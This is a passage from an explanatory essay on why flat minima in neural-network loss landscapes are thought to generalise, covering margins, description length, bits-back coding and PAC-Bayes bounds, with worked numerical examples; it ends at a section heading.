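# Why flat minima are expected to generalise better, and the analogy with maximum-margin classifiers

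## Loss landscapes, flat minima, generalisation and margins

A flat minimum is a setting of a model's parameters that fits the training data well and still does so when the parameters change slightly. A sharp minimum fits the data equally well, but a small change in the parameters makes the fit much worse. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that neural networks at flat minima do better on new data, and experiments by Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea some twenty years later. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still call the connection a "widely discussed heuristic". Explanations of the connection often draw on an older and better understood result about linear classifiers, which are guaranteed low error on new data when they keep a wide margin between the two classes.

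### Fitting the training data and predicting new data

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Given an image, it returns a probability for each possible label. Training changes the parameters so as to lower the training loss, the network's average error on the examples in the training set. The usual loss for classification, in the form that Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, give it, is

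L(θ) = (1/n) Σ −log p(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters, n is the number of training examples, and p is the probability that the network with parameters θ assigns to the correct label yᵢ of example xᵢ. The loss on an example is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in that direction.

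If a model has only two parameters, we can draw its training loss as a landscape, with the parameters as map coordinates and the loss as altitude. Training moves downhill on this landscape. We can't draw the landscape of a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, but every setting of the parameters still has a loss, and slope and curvature still have exact meanings. A minimum is a low point of the landscape, and its basin is the region around it where the loss stays below some chosen level.

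What matters in use is the test error, the share of new examples from the same source as the training set that the model gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) note in *Statistical Learning Theory*, a small gap means only that the training error is a good estimate of the test error. A classifier that guesses at random has almost no gap but is useless. Large networks, however, often interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example exactly. Their training error is then zero, so the gap equals the test error.

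Models that fit their training data perfectly can differ widely in how well they generalise. Huang and colleagues showed this by using SGD to train two models on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. One was a ResNet-18, a convolutional neural network, with 269,722 parameters. The other was a linear model with 298,369 parameters, whose inputs were the pixel intensities and their pairwise products. Both had more than five parameters per training image and reached perfect accuracy on the training set. On test images, the network scored 92% and the linear model 49%.

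So neither the training score nor the number of parameters distinguishes good solutions from bad ones. The architecture doesn't exclude the bad solutions either, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a convolutional network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and got 100% accuracy on the training images and 86% on the test images. When they trained the same network with every training label replaced by a random one, it again reached 100% on the training images, but only about 10% on the test set, which is chance level. Such a network can fit the true training labels and, at the same time, a batch of wrong labels on other images, so it can have a perfect training score and still fail on new data. Huang and colleagues built such networks on purpose. The usual precautions against overfitting don't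 explain why ordinary training avoids them. In the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, adding weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and random cropping of the images raised the test accuracy only from 86% to 89%.

Something other than fit to the data must therefore favour the good solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a textbook case of what philosophers call underdetermination: many models fit all the data but differ everywhere else, so the learning algorithm has to select one somehow. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects to treating this as a peculiarity of neural networks. A polynomial of very high order, with each coefficient penalised more heavily the higher its order, can fit pure noise perfectly. Yet when the data lie on a straight line, it returns a straight line, because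 that has the lowest penalty of all the curves that fit. Wilson recommends a flexible model with a soft preference among the solutions that fit. That seems right as far as it goes, but the polynomial's preference was written down explicitly, whereas nobody did this for neural networks. Flatness is one candidate for what their preference might be.

### Four measures of flatness

With a single parameter, a flat minimum is a wide bottom in the loss curve and a sharp minimum is a narrow one. With many parameters, the loss can rise steeply in one direction and hardly at all in another, so a measure of flatness has to combine all the directions into one number. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) compares the main definitions of flatness, which do this in different ways.

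Two of these measures use the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss. At a smooth minimum the slope is zero, so a small move δ of the parameters raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes it as the measure commonly used in practice, with smaller values meaning flatter minima. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. Wu (2025) explains in *Implicit Bias/Regularization I* that the largest eigenvalue determines how much the loss rises under the worst small move of a given length, while the trace determines how much it rises on average under small random moves.

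The other two measures don't use derivatives. One is the largest rise in the loss within a chosen radius of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues divide this rise by one plus the loss at the minimum, which makes no difference when that loss is zero. The other is the basin volume, which is larger for flatter minima. It is the volume of the connected region of parameter space around the minimum where the loss stays within a chosen amount of its lowest value.

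The loss 0.5(100u² + v²) has two parameters, u and v, and its minimum is at u = v = 0. Its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the trace is 101. Within a radius of 0.1 of the minimum, the loss is highest along u, where it reaches 0.5 × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The basin in which the loss stays below 0.5 is an ellipse that extends 0.1 from the centre along u and 1 along v. Its area, the two-parameter equivalent of volume, is π × 0.1 × 1, or about 0.314. The table compares this long, narrow valley with two round bowls.

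| Loss near the minimum | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Worst loss within radius 0.1 | Area of basin below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5(100u² + v²) | 100 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.314 |
| 0.5(60u² + 60v²) | 60 | 120 | 0.3 | 0.052 |
| 0.5(40u² + 40v²) | 40 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.079 |

The valley is flatter than the first bowl by trace and area, but sharper by largest eigenvalue and worst loss. Compared with the second bowl, it is sharper by trace, largest eigenvalue and worst loss, but still flatter by area, by a factor of four. The largest eigenvalue and the worst loss give the same ranking in both comparisons because these surfaces are exactly quadratic. On a real loss surface, they can disagree once the radius is large enough for the curvature to change within it.

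The disagreement matters more in a real network than in two dimensions. Huang and Deng report that the Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. The largest eigenvalue does not reflect the many near zero, but these have the most influence on the volume of a quadratic basin, which depends on the product of all the eigenvalues. The near-zero eigenvalues also make the bowl an imperfect picture. Many minima of large networks lie along connected valleys of nearly constant loss, and one can often move from one good solution to another without increasing the loss. Another problem is that all these measures can change under a reparametrisation, a change of parameters that leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

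### Linear classifiers and the margin

A linear classifier sorts points into two classes, +1 and −1, by computing w·x + b and looking at the sign. Here x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The points where w·x + b equals zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane beyond that. If the classifier gets every training example right, its margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example:

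g = min over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖

Dividing by ‖w‖, the length of w, makes g a true distance. Without this division, doubling w and b would appear to double the margin even though the boundary had not moved.

Suppose the training set has two examples of class +1, at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two of class −1, at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The vertical line through the origin separates the classes with a margin of 2. The diagonal line y = x also separates them, but with a margin of only about 0.71. Both lines have zero training error. A new example of class +1 at (1.2, 1.3) is less than one unit from the training example at (2, 1), but only the vertical line classifies it correctly. No separating line can have a margin greater than 2, because the nearest points of opposite classes are 4 apart, so the vertical line is the maximum-margin classifier. The support vector machine, a learning method from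 the 1990s, computes the maximum-margin classifier for any training set that a hyperplane can separate.

The example justifies a wide margin by assuming that new points fall near old ones of the same class. The classical argument doesn't require this assumption and relies instead on capacity. Capacity measures how flexible a family of classifiers is, as the largest number k of points that the family can label in every possible way. If a family can fit any labels, then finding a member that fits the real ones is no evidence that it has learned a pattern. When k is small compared with the number of training examples, a good fit is unlikely to happen by chance, so the training error is a fair guide to the test error.

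For hyperplanes in d dimensions with no condition on the margin, the capacity is d + 1, which is hopeless when d runs to the millions. A margin changes this, and a few lines show why. Take k points within distance R of the origin, and suppose that for each of the 2ᵏ ways of labelling them some hyperplane through the origin, with w of length one, separates them with margin at least g. For any labelling, yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is then at least g for every point. Adding up over the points gives kg ≤ w·(Σyᵢxᵢ), and since w has length one, the vector Σyᵢxᵢ must be at least kg long. But averaged over all labellings, the squared length of that vector is just the sum of the squared lengths of the points, because the cross terms cancel, and this sum is at most kR². Some labelling therefore gives a vector of squared length no more than kR². For that labelling k²g² ≤ kR², and hence

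k ≤ R²/g²

This bound does not depend on the dimension. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf quote a version for hyperplanes that need not pass through the origin, in which the capacity is at most min(d, 4R²/g²) + 1. With a million dimensions, R = 1 and g = 0.1, requiring the margin lowers the capacity from 1,000,001 to at most 401.

They also warn that this bound applies to a family of classifiers whose margin is known in advance, whereas in practice the margin is measured from the data. Later theorems hold for every classifier and every margin at once, so one can train first and measure the margin afterwards. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) trace these results back to 1999 in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*. For a classifier that separates n training examples with margin g, the leading term in the bound on its test error is R²/(g²n), up to logarithmic factors. Larsen and Schalburg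 proved a version that matches the known lower bound up to a constant, so the theory for linear classifiers is nearly complete.

A neural network also has a decision boundary, but it is curved, and "margin" can then mean two things. The input margin is the smallest distance in input space from a training example to the boundary. The output margin is how far the score of the correct class exceeds the next highest score. For a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1, the size of w·x + b is the distance to the boundary, so the distinction hardly arises, but in a network the two margins can differ widely. Huang and colleagues connect flatness with the input margin. Changing a network's parameters shifts its boundary, and if the training examples keep their labels as it shifts, the boundary was presumably well away from them.

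### The hypothesis and its two halves

The "flat minima hypothesis" is that large networks generalise well because training leads them to flat minima. Wu splits it into two statements, which need separate evidence: SGD converges to flatter minima, and flatter minima generalise better.

A simple calculation supports the first. On a surface of the form 0.5au², plain gradient descent with step size η multiplies u by 1 − ηa at every step, so it can settle only if the curvature a is below 2/η. With η = 0.03, the limit is about 67. In the valley of the table, where the curvature along u is 100, each step doubles the distance from the bottom and flips its sign, so the parameters leave the valley. In either of the round bowls, they settle. The step size thus rules out the minimum with the largest basin of the three, which shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Random noise may add to the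 effect. According to *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and higher test error, and suggested that the noisier steps of small batches push the parameters out of sharp basins. Huang and Deng report that when each step uses the whole training set, the largest eigenvalue tends to climb during training until it reaches about 2/η, while the noise of small batches typically holds it lower. On this evidence, a "flat" minimum is roughly one that is no sharper than the step size and the noise allow.

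The second half can fail even where the first holds. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, studied small networks with a single input. Earlier work had proved that flat solutions in this setting cannot overfit under squared loss. Under logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss defined above, Qiao and Wang constructed networks that fit any labels, including random ones, at arbitrarily flat points. If an example's correct label outscores the other by m, the example contributes log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) to the loss. The curvature of that function is roughly e⁻ᵐ, which is below 0.00005 at m = 10. Making m very large for every example therefore flattens the loss surface, even if the labels are random. These solutions lie far out in parameter space, and Qiao and Wang also proved that, given some further conditions, flat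 solutions do generalise over the range of inputs where the predictions remain uncertain.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general difficulty for the second half. The classical theorems, including the margin bound, tie good generalisation to the capacity of a whole family of models. Flatness is a property of one trained model, and they know of no comparable theorem for any such property that holds without an assumption about the data. Saying that training tends towards a certain kind of solution explains its success only if there is a reason why such solutions should suit the problem.

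## The simplicity argument: parameters in a wide basin need less precision

The most familiar argument for flat minima is usually drawn as two loss curves. The test curve has the same shape as the training curve but is shifted slightly sideways, because it comes from a different sample of examples. Training stops at the bottom of the training curve. If the curvature there is a and the shift is Δ, the test loss at that point exceeds its minimum by aΔ²/2. With a shift of 0.1, the excess is 0.5 at curvature 100 and 0.005 at curvature 1. He, Huang and Yuan call this a plausible explanation of why flat minima do better in *Asymmetric Valleys* (2019), and versions of the drawing appear in much of the literature.

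### What the shifted-loss picture assumes

The calculation uses the same Δ for both minima. Nothing in the drawing justifies that, and in linear regression it is false.

Suppose each output is y = βx + noise, where the noise has variance σ², and we estimate β from n examples by minimising half the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)²

The curvature of this loss is a = (1/n) Σ xᵢ², the average squared input. Its minimum lies at β + Σxᵢεᵢ / Σxᵢ², where εᵢ is the noise on example i, so the distance between the estimate and the true value has variance σ²/(na). Large inputs make the loss sharp, and they also pin the parameter down more precisely. On new examples with inputs of the same average size, the expected excess loss is

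½ · a · σ²/(na) = σ²/(2n)

and the curvature has cancelled. With σ² = 1 and n = 1,000, the typical shift is 0.0032 at curvature 100 and 0.032 at curvature 1, and the excess loss is 0.0005 in both cases. With d parameters the same cancellation happens along each of the d perpendicular directions of the Hessian, so the total is σ²d/(2n), whatever the curvatures are. (This is exact if the new inputs have the same average squares and products as the training inputs, and a good approximation otherwise when n is much larger than d. It also assumes that the true relation really is linear.)

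The flat minimum does worse if sampling noise tilts the training loss by a small constant slope c instead of sliding it sideways. The minimum then moves by c/a, and the excess test loss is a(c/a)²/2 = c²/(2a), which is a hundred times larger at the flat minimum than at the sharp one. In linear regression, however, the typical squared slope grows in proportion to the curvature, so the typical excess loss is the same at both minima.

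Flat minima may still generalise better in neural networks, which usually have more parameters than examples and so fall outside the regression result. But the picture alone doesn't show that they do. The argument also needs a reason why shifts along sharp directions should be as large as shifts along flat ones.

### Asymmetric valleys

Haowei He and colleagues kept the shift but changed the shape of the curve. They found that the valleys around trained networks are often lopsided, with a steep wall on one side and a gentle slope on the other. In a ResNet-110, a convolutional network with 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the slope along one direction between 0.6 and 2.0 units from the solution. It was below 0.03 on the gentle side and above 0.45 on the steep side.

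In such a valley, a point slightly to the gentle side of the training minimum has a lower test loss, on average, than the minimum itself. Suppose the test loss is the training loss shifted by 1 unit, to the left or right with equal probability, and we move the solution 0.2 units from the minimum towards the gentle side. If the shift had left the solution on the steep wall, the move lowers the test loss by at least 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. If it had left it on the gentle slope, the move raises the test loss by at most 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006. On average, the move lowers the test loss by at least 0.042, even though it raises the training loss. He et al. proved a general version of this result that adds up the gains over many lopsided directions.

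They also looked for the shift itself. Along one direction in the ResNet-110, sliding the test loss sideways by 0.4 reduced the largest gap between the two curves from 0.22 to 0.03, and they report similar matches for other directions, networks and datasets. This is decent evidence that something like a sideways shift happens. However, the theorem assumes that the size of the shift comes from the same range in every direction, and this assumption fails in linear regression. Matching the curves one direction at a time doesn't show whether steep directions shift as far as flat ones.

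The work has a practical use in weight averaging, which means averaging the parameters that SGD visits late in training. SGD bounces between the two walls of a valley and spends more steps on the gentle side, where the gradient is small, so the average lands on that side. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder than CIFAR-10, an averaged ResNet-164 scored 97.5% on the training images and 80.7% on the test images. When He and colleagues continued training from the averaged parameters with plain SGD at a small step size, the training score rose to 99.1% and the test score fell to 76.6%. The difference in test score was much smaller for a ResNet-110, 78.9% against 78.3%.

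No barrier separated the averaged solution from the plain one, so both lay in the same basin. But when He and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions, the averaged solution looked like a wider minimum. They saw the same illusion with solutions from small-batch and large-batch training. Some reported comparisons between "flat" and "sharp" minima may therefore compare two points in the same asymmetric basin.

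### Counting bits

A stronger argument is based on how much information a trained network contains. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp framed this as a communication problem. A sender has the training inputs and their correct outputs, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender can transmit the outputs by sending a network and a list of corrections for its errors. If the network takes more bits to send than it saves in corrections, training it gains the sender nothing. The minimum description length principle, developed by Jorma Rissanen, recommends the model that minimises the total number of bits needed for the network and the corrections.

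A parameter takes fewer bits to specify in a wider minimum. If it can lie anywhere in a range of length R, and any value within an interval of width t does equally well, we only need to specify which of R/t intervals it is in, which takes log₂(R/t) bits. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each in a range of length 2. If every parameter needs a tolerance of 0.002, each takes log₂(1,000) = 9.97 bits, and the network takes about 9,970. If the minimum is sixteen times wider in every direction, a tolerance of 0.032 is enough, so each parameter takes 5.97 bits, four fewer than before, and the network takes about 5,970.

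In a direction of curvature a, a parameter can move by √(2τ/a) before the loss has risen by τ. This tolerance is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature requires log₂(10), or about 3.3, extra bits. The total over all directions is a constant plus half the sum of log₂ aᵢ, which equals another constant minus log₂ of the basin volume. This version of the argument therefore supports volume over the other measures of flatness. Of the three surfaces compared earlier, the long valley with curvatures 100 and 1 needs the fewest bits, although it has the largest top eigenvalue. It needs 2 bits fewer than the round bowl with curvature 40 and 2.6 fewer than the one with curvature 60.

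Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method on this idea in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). They first fix a tolerable training error. For any set of parameters that meets it, they take the largest surrounding box, with edges parallel to the parameter axes, in which the error never exceeds that level. Half the length of each edge is the precision needed for the corresponding parameter, and the number of bits needed to specify all the parameters is minus the sum of the logarithms of these half-lengths. Their method then lowers the training error and the number of bits together. It needs second derivatives, but the computation required for a given network grows no faster than that of ordinary training.

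Many boxes of different shapes can meet the same error limit, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber add a second condition to choose between them. Shifting a parameter by its full tolerance should change the network's outputs by the same amount, whichever parameter is shifted. For a given box volume, this minimises the expected description length of the box's centre. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, takes the condition to mean that flatness alone does not ensure a short description, and that a minimum should be equally flat for each parameter.

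In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's first experiment, the task was to decide whether a point's horizontal coordinate was positive, given 200 noisy examples, some with wrong labels. No classifier could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit. Ten trained with the new method from the same starting parameters ended between 0.00 and 0.25 points above it. Ordinary training kept changing the weights to fit the mislabelled points, while under the new method the weights stopped changing. The new method also shut off all but one hidden unit and set the useless vertical input's weight to zero. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gain came from flatness and how much from having a very small network, though they would regard these as the same thing.

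A network with millions of parameters can still be simple in the sense that it gives a short description of its training data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports experiments in which deep networks compressed their training data even when the compressed size included the encoding of the parameters.

### From a short description to low test error

So far the argument shows only that flat minima take few bits to write down. A short piece of probability theory connects this to performance on new data.

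Choose a code before seeing any data. It has at most 2ᴮ messages of B bits, so it can describe at most 2ᴮ networks with that many bits. Take one of these networks whose true test error is above r. The chance that it nevertheless gets all n training examples right is at most (1 − r)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−rn). The chance that any bad network among the 2ᴮ gets a perfect training score is therefore less than 2ᴮexp(−rn). Let α be the risk of failure we are willing to run, and set this expression equal to α. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, every network that has a B-bit description and a perfect training score has a test error of at most

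r = (B ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / n

With 60,000 training examples and α = 0.05, the guaranteed test error is below about 11.5% for the network that needs 9,970 bits and below about 6.9% for the one that needs 5,970 bits. The guarantee applies to the network after rounding, so the rounded network must still fit every training example. Parameters in a flat minimum can usually be rounded more coarsely before that fit is lost, so they need fewer bits.

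The derivation's only assumption about the data is that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. It also partly addresses the difficulty Sterkenburg and colleagues raised, that the classical theorems concern families of models whereas flatness is a property of a single model. A network with a B-bit description belongs to a family of at most 2ᴮ networks, and the proof relies on the size of that family.

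### Noise instead of rounding

Hinton and van Camp had a more elegant scheme than rounding to a grid, in which the sender describes each parameter as a noisy quantity with a mean and a spread. They showed with their "bits back" argument that this takes fewer bits, even though the sender describes each parameter with two numbers instead of one.

Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a probability distribution P for the parameter, the prior. After training, the sender has a second distribution Q, centred on the trained value and as wide as the network will tolerate. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one precise value from Q, and sends that value in the code based on P. This takes many bits, because the value is very precise. The receiver decodes the network and the corrections, and now has all the training outputs. By running the same training method on them, the receiver also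 obtains Q, and from Q and the precise value can work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have therefore come across as well, and they count as a refund. They could have been any message the sender wanted to transmit. The net cost is, on average,

KL(Q‖P) = average over Q of ln(Q/P)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far Q departs from P. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits Wallace with introducing bits-back coding in 1990, three years before Hinton and van Camp.

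For Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, an exact formula gives the number of bits. Suppose the prior P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained parameter is 0.5. If the parameter tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, it needs 9.4 bits. At 0.016 it needs 5.4 bits, so sixteen times the tolerance again means four fewer bits. If it tolerates noise as wide as the prior, it needs 0.18 bits.

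Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a task where overfitting was nearly certain. They trained a network with 521 parameters on only 105 cases to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. They measured squared error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average. Without any penalty, the network scored 0.967, hardly better than guessing the average. Penalising the information in the parameters reduced this to 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 they got from carefully tuned weight decay.

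They also reported that the solution with the shortest total description was a useless network that gave every molecule the same prediction. They had to phase in the penalty gradually to keep training from settling on it. They call this "a serious embarrassment", either for the principle or for their way of describing the parameters. I think it happened because the dataset was small. With only 105 cases, there are few bits to save on corrections, so almost any network takes more bits to describe than it saves. In any case, the solution with the shortest description need not predict well. The theorem above guarantees low test error only for a network that has a short description and also fits the data.

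### The PAC-Bayes bound

The noisy version has its own theorem, the PAC-Bayes bound, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give it in a form due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger. Fix a prior P over parameter settings before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of n training examples, the following holds for every distribution Q at once:

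kl(r̂, r) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/α)) / (n − 1)

Here r̂ is the average training error of networks drawn at random from Q, and r is their average test error. The function kl on the left measures how far apart two error rates are: kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It is at least 2(q − p)², so the bound implies that r exceeds r̂ by at most the square root of half the right-hand side. If r̂ is zero, kl(0, r) equals −ln(1 − r), which is at least r, so r is at most the right-hand side. The bound then has the same form as the counting bound, with KL(Q‖P) in place of B ln 2.

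For the simplest choice of P and Q, the complexity term takes two lines to work out. Let Q be Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in every direction around the trained parameters θ, and let P be the same noise around zero. At a point x, the logarithm of Q/P is

(‖x‖² − ‖x − θ‖²) / (2s²) = (2x·θ − ‖θ‖²) / (2s²)

The average of x under Q is θ, so the average of this expression is

KL(Q‖P) = ‖θ‖² / (2s²)

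Suppose θ has length 20 and there are 60,000 training examples, again with α = 0.05. If the network keeps a perfect training score under noise of scale 0.2, the complexity term is 400/0.08 = 5,000, and the bound guarantees a test error below 8.4%. If it tolerates noise only up to scale 0.1, the term is 20,000 and the guarantee weakens to 33%. At a noise scale of 0.05, the term is 80,000 and the bound exceeds 100%. Such a bound is called vacuous because every possible error rate satisfies it.

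In practice more noise also means more training errors, so there is a best scale somewhere in between. Noise of scale s raises the training loss by about ½s²T, where T is the trace of the Hessian. As a rough guide, use this rise in place of the noisy training error and add the complexity term divided by n, as in the approximation that Dziugaite and Roy give for training error near zero. The total,

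½s²T + ‖θ‖² / (2s²n),

is smallest when s² = ‖θ‖/√(nT), and its value there is ‖θ‖√(T/n). With the same length and the same number of examples, that is 8% for a trace of 1 and 82% for a trace of 100.

The bound thus depends on the length of θ as well as on flatness, and doubling that length loosens it as much as quadrupling the trace. This explains how the bound can hold for Qiao and Wang's flat networks. Their true error is 50%, so if a noisy version of such a network still fits the random training labels, its complexity term has to be large. In these solutions, ‖θ‖ is very large.

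The scale s appears in the prior, which has to be fixed before seeing the data, so one can't simply train the network, measure how much noise it tolerates and set s to match. The usual remedy is to list candidate scales in advance and divide the permitted risk α among them. After training, one can then pick whichever candidate gives the best bound. With 100 candidates sharing the risk equally, ln(n/α) becomes ln(100n/α). This adds only 4.6 to a numerator that typically runs to thousands, so the bound barely loosens.

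A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only the noisy network, which adds fresh noise to its parameters each time it makes a prediction, and not the trained network at the centre of the noise. The trained network usually does better than the noisy one, as one would expect, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Bounds for real networks

For a long time nobody could get a useful bound from such a theorem for a network with more parameters than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy did so in 2017. They trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then searched for the distribution Q that gave the best bound, starting at the SGD solution and adjusting its centre and a separate noise level for every parameter. They centred the prior on the random values from which training had started, which is legitimate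 because those values don't depend on the data. The bound therefore grows with the distance from the starting point instead of the distance from zero.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, trained network | Test error, noisy network | KL(Q‖P) | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
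| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 units | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The contrast between the first row and the last is the best evidence here for the simplicity argument. The two networks have the same architecture, and both fit their training labels almost perfectly. With the true labels, the solution is in a region wide enough to give a complexity term of about 5,000. With random labels, the lowest complexity term Dziugaite and Roy could find was about 200,000, and even then the noisy network got 11% of its training examples wrong.

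The bounds are less impressive as predictions of test error. They are five to six times the noisy networks' actual error, and they don't correctly identify the best network. The network with three hidden layers had the lowest test error of all, but the second-weakest bound among the networks trained on true labels. Differences of half a percentage point are too small to support a strong conclusion, but the bound does seem to grow with network size when the test error doesn't.

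That gap remains for whole networks. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) still describes the best bounds on the true error of neural networks as much weaker than estimates from held-out data. For large language models, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds on the parameters are often vacuous.

Recent successes with language models come from describing only a small change to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) further trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, rewarding it for correct answers, as checked by a program. They first trained a fairly large update, then trained a far smaller one to imitate the result and rounded each of its numbers to one of five levels.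 The theorem counts only the final description, so the search for a good solution can be as elaborate as one likes. The small updates kept 84–97% of the larger ones' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues instead used LoRA, a standard method for training a compact update, without the extreme compression, the bound for this model was vacuous.

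Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, found the same pattern in models that judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. Their most compact update to one judge with 8 billion parameters took 80 bits, made up of one two-bit number for each of its 32 layers and 16 bits for a common scale. On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 examples, updates of this type gave upper bounds on the error rate of between 16.9% and 22.6% across five judges. Standard LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and their bounds were vacuous. The simple counting formula explains this, since 0.8 million bits times ln 2, divided by 300,000, is already 1.8. The length of the update mattered much more than the size of the underlying model.

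These results support the claim that short descriptions lead to good guarantees. They are weaker evidence about flatness, since the compact updates are short mainly because they contain so few numbers. Most of their loss in accuracy relative to LoRA was also there before any rounding. Lamb and colleagues did find a trade-off in precision. On their two smallest datasets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, rounding each number to 2 bits gave the best average bounds. On the two largest, 4 bits worked better, because coarser rounding saved fewer bits per example and the damage it did outweighed the saving.

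### The code has to come first

Every version of the argument requires a code or prior fixed before looking at the training data. Otherwise the argument fails, because one could assign the message "1" to whatever network training produced, even one that had memorised random labels, and count its description length as one bit.

Researchers have not always met this condition. Hinton and van Camp let the data shape their prior, remarked that this was "a funny kind of prior", and ignored the bits needed to send its settings. That does no harm if the aim is a good training method, but it would invalidate a guarantee. In the work of Lamb and colleagues, the 8 billion parameters of the underlying judge add no bits to the message because they belong to the decoder, which the sender and receiver both have from the start. This is legitimate only if the judge did not learn from the examples now used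 to certify it.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber said an advantage of their method was that it did not need a good prior over parameters. Their longer article, *Flat Minima* (1997), instead puts a prior on the functions a network can compute, so the method still depends on a choice of prior. Even the simple formula log₂(R/t) contains a prior, since it treats all values in the range R as equally likely and measures t in the units of the parameters. Changing the units or coordinates can therefore change how many bits the same function appears to need, which is the basis for the objection that one function can sit in a sharp or a flat minimum.

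The argument also depends on assumptions about the problem. The 1994 paper explicitly assumes that the true relation can be modelled without knowing every parameter exactly. Takeishi likewise says that the benefit of seeking flat minima can't be guaranteed without further assumptions about the data and the architecture. The theorems imply that a network will do well if it fits the data and has a short description, but they don't guarantee that such a network exists for a given problem or that SGD will find it.

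A network can also have a short description without being flat. In the earlier example of 1,000 parameters with range 2, the plain code needs 9,970 bits at the fine tolerance of 0.002. Before seeing the data, we could instead choose a code that uses one bit to record whether a parameter is exactly zero and encodes its value only if it isn't, which takes another 9.97 bits at this tolerance. A network with 900 zeros then needs 900 + 100 × 10.97, or about 2,000 bits, and the counting bound guarantees a test error below 2.4%. The flat network's basin is sixteen times wider in every direction, but with its tolerance of 0.032 and no zeros, it needs 6,970 bits in this code, and the bound guarantees only a test error below 8.1%.

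## The margin argument for linear classifiers

In the simplicity argument, a good solution is one whose parameters can change somewhat without spoiling the fit to the training data. For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how far they can change. If all the inputs have the same length, this distance is the margin divided by that length.

### The margin as a radius

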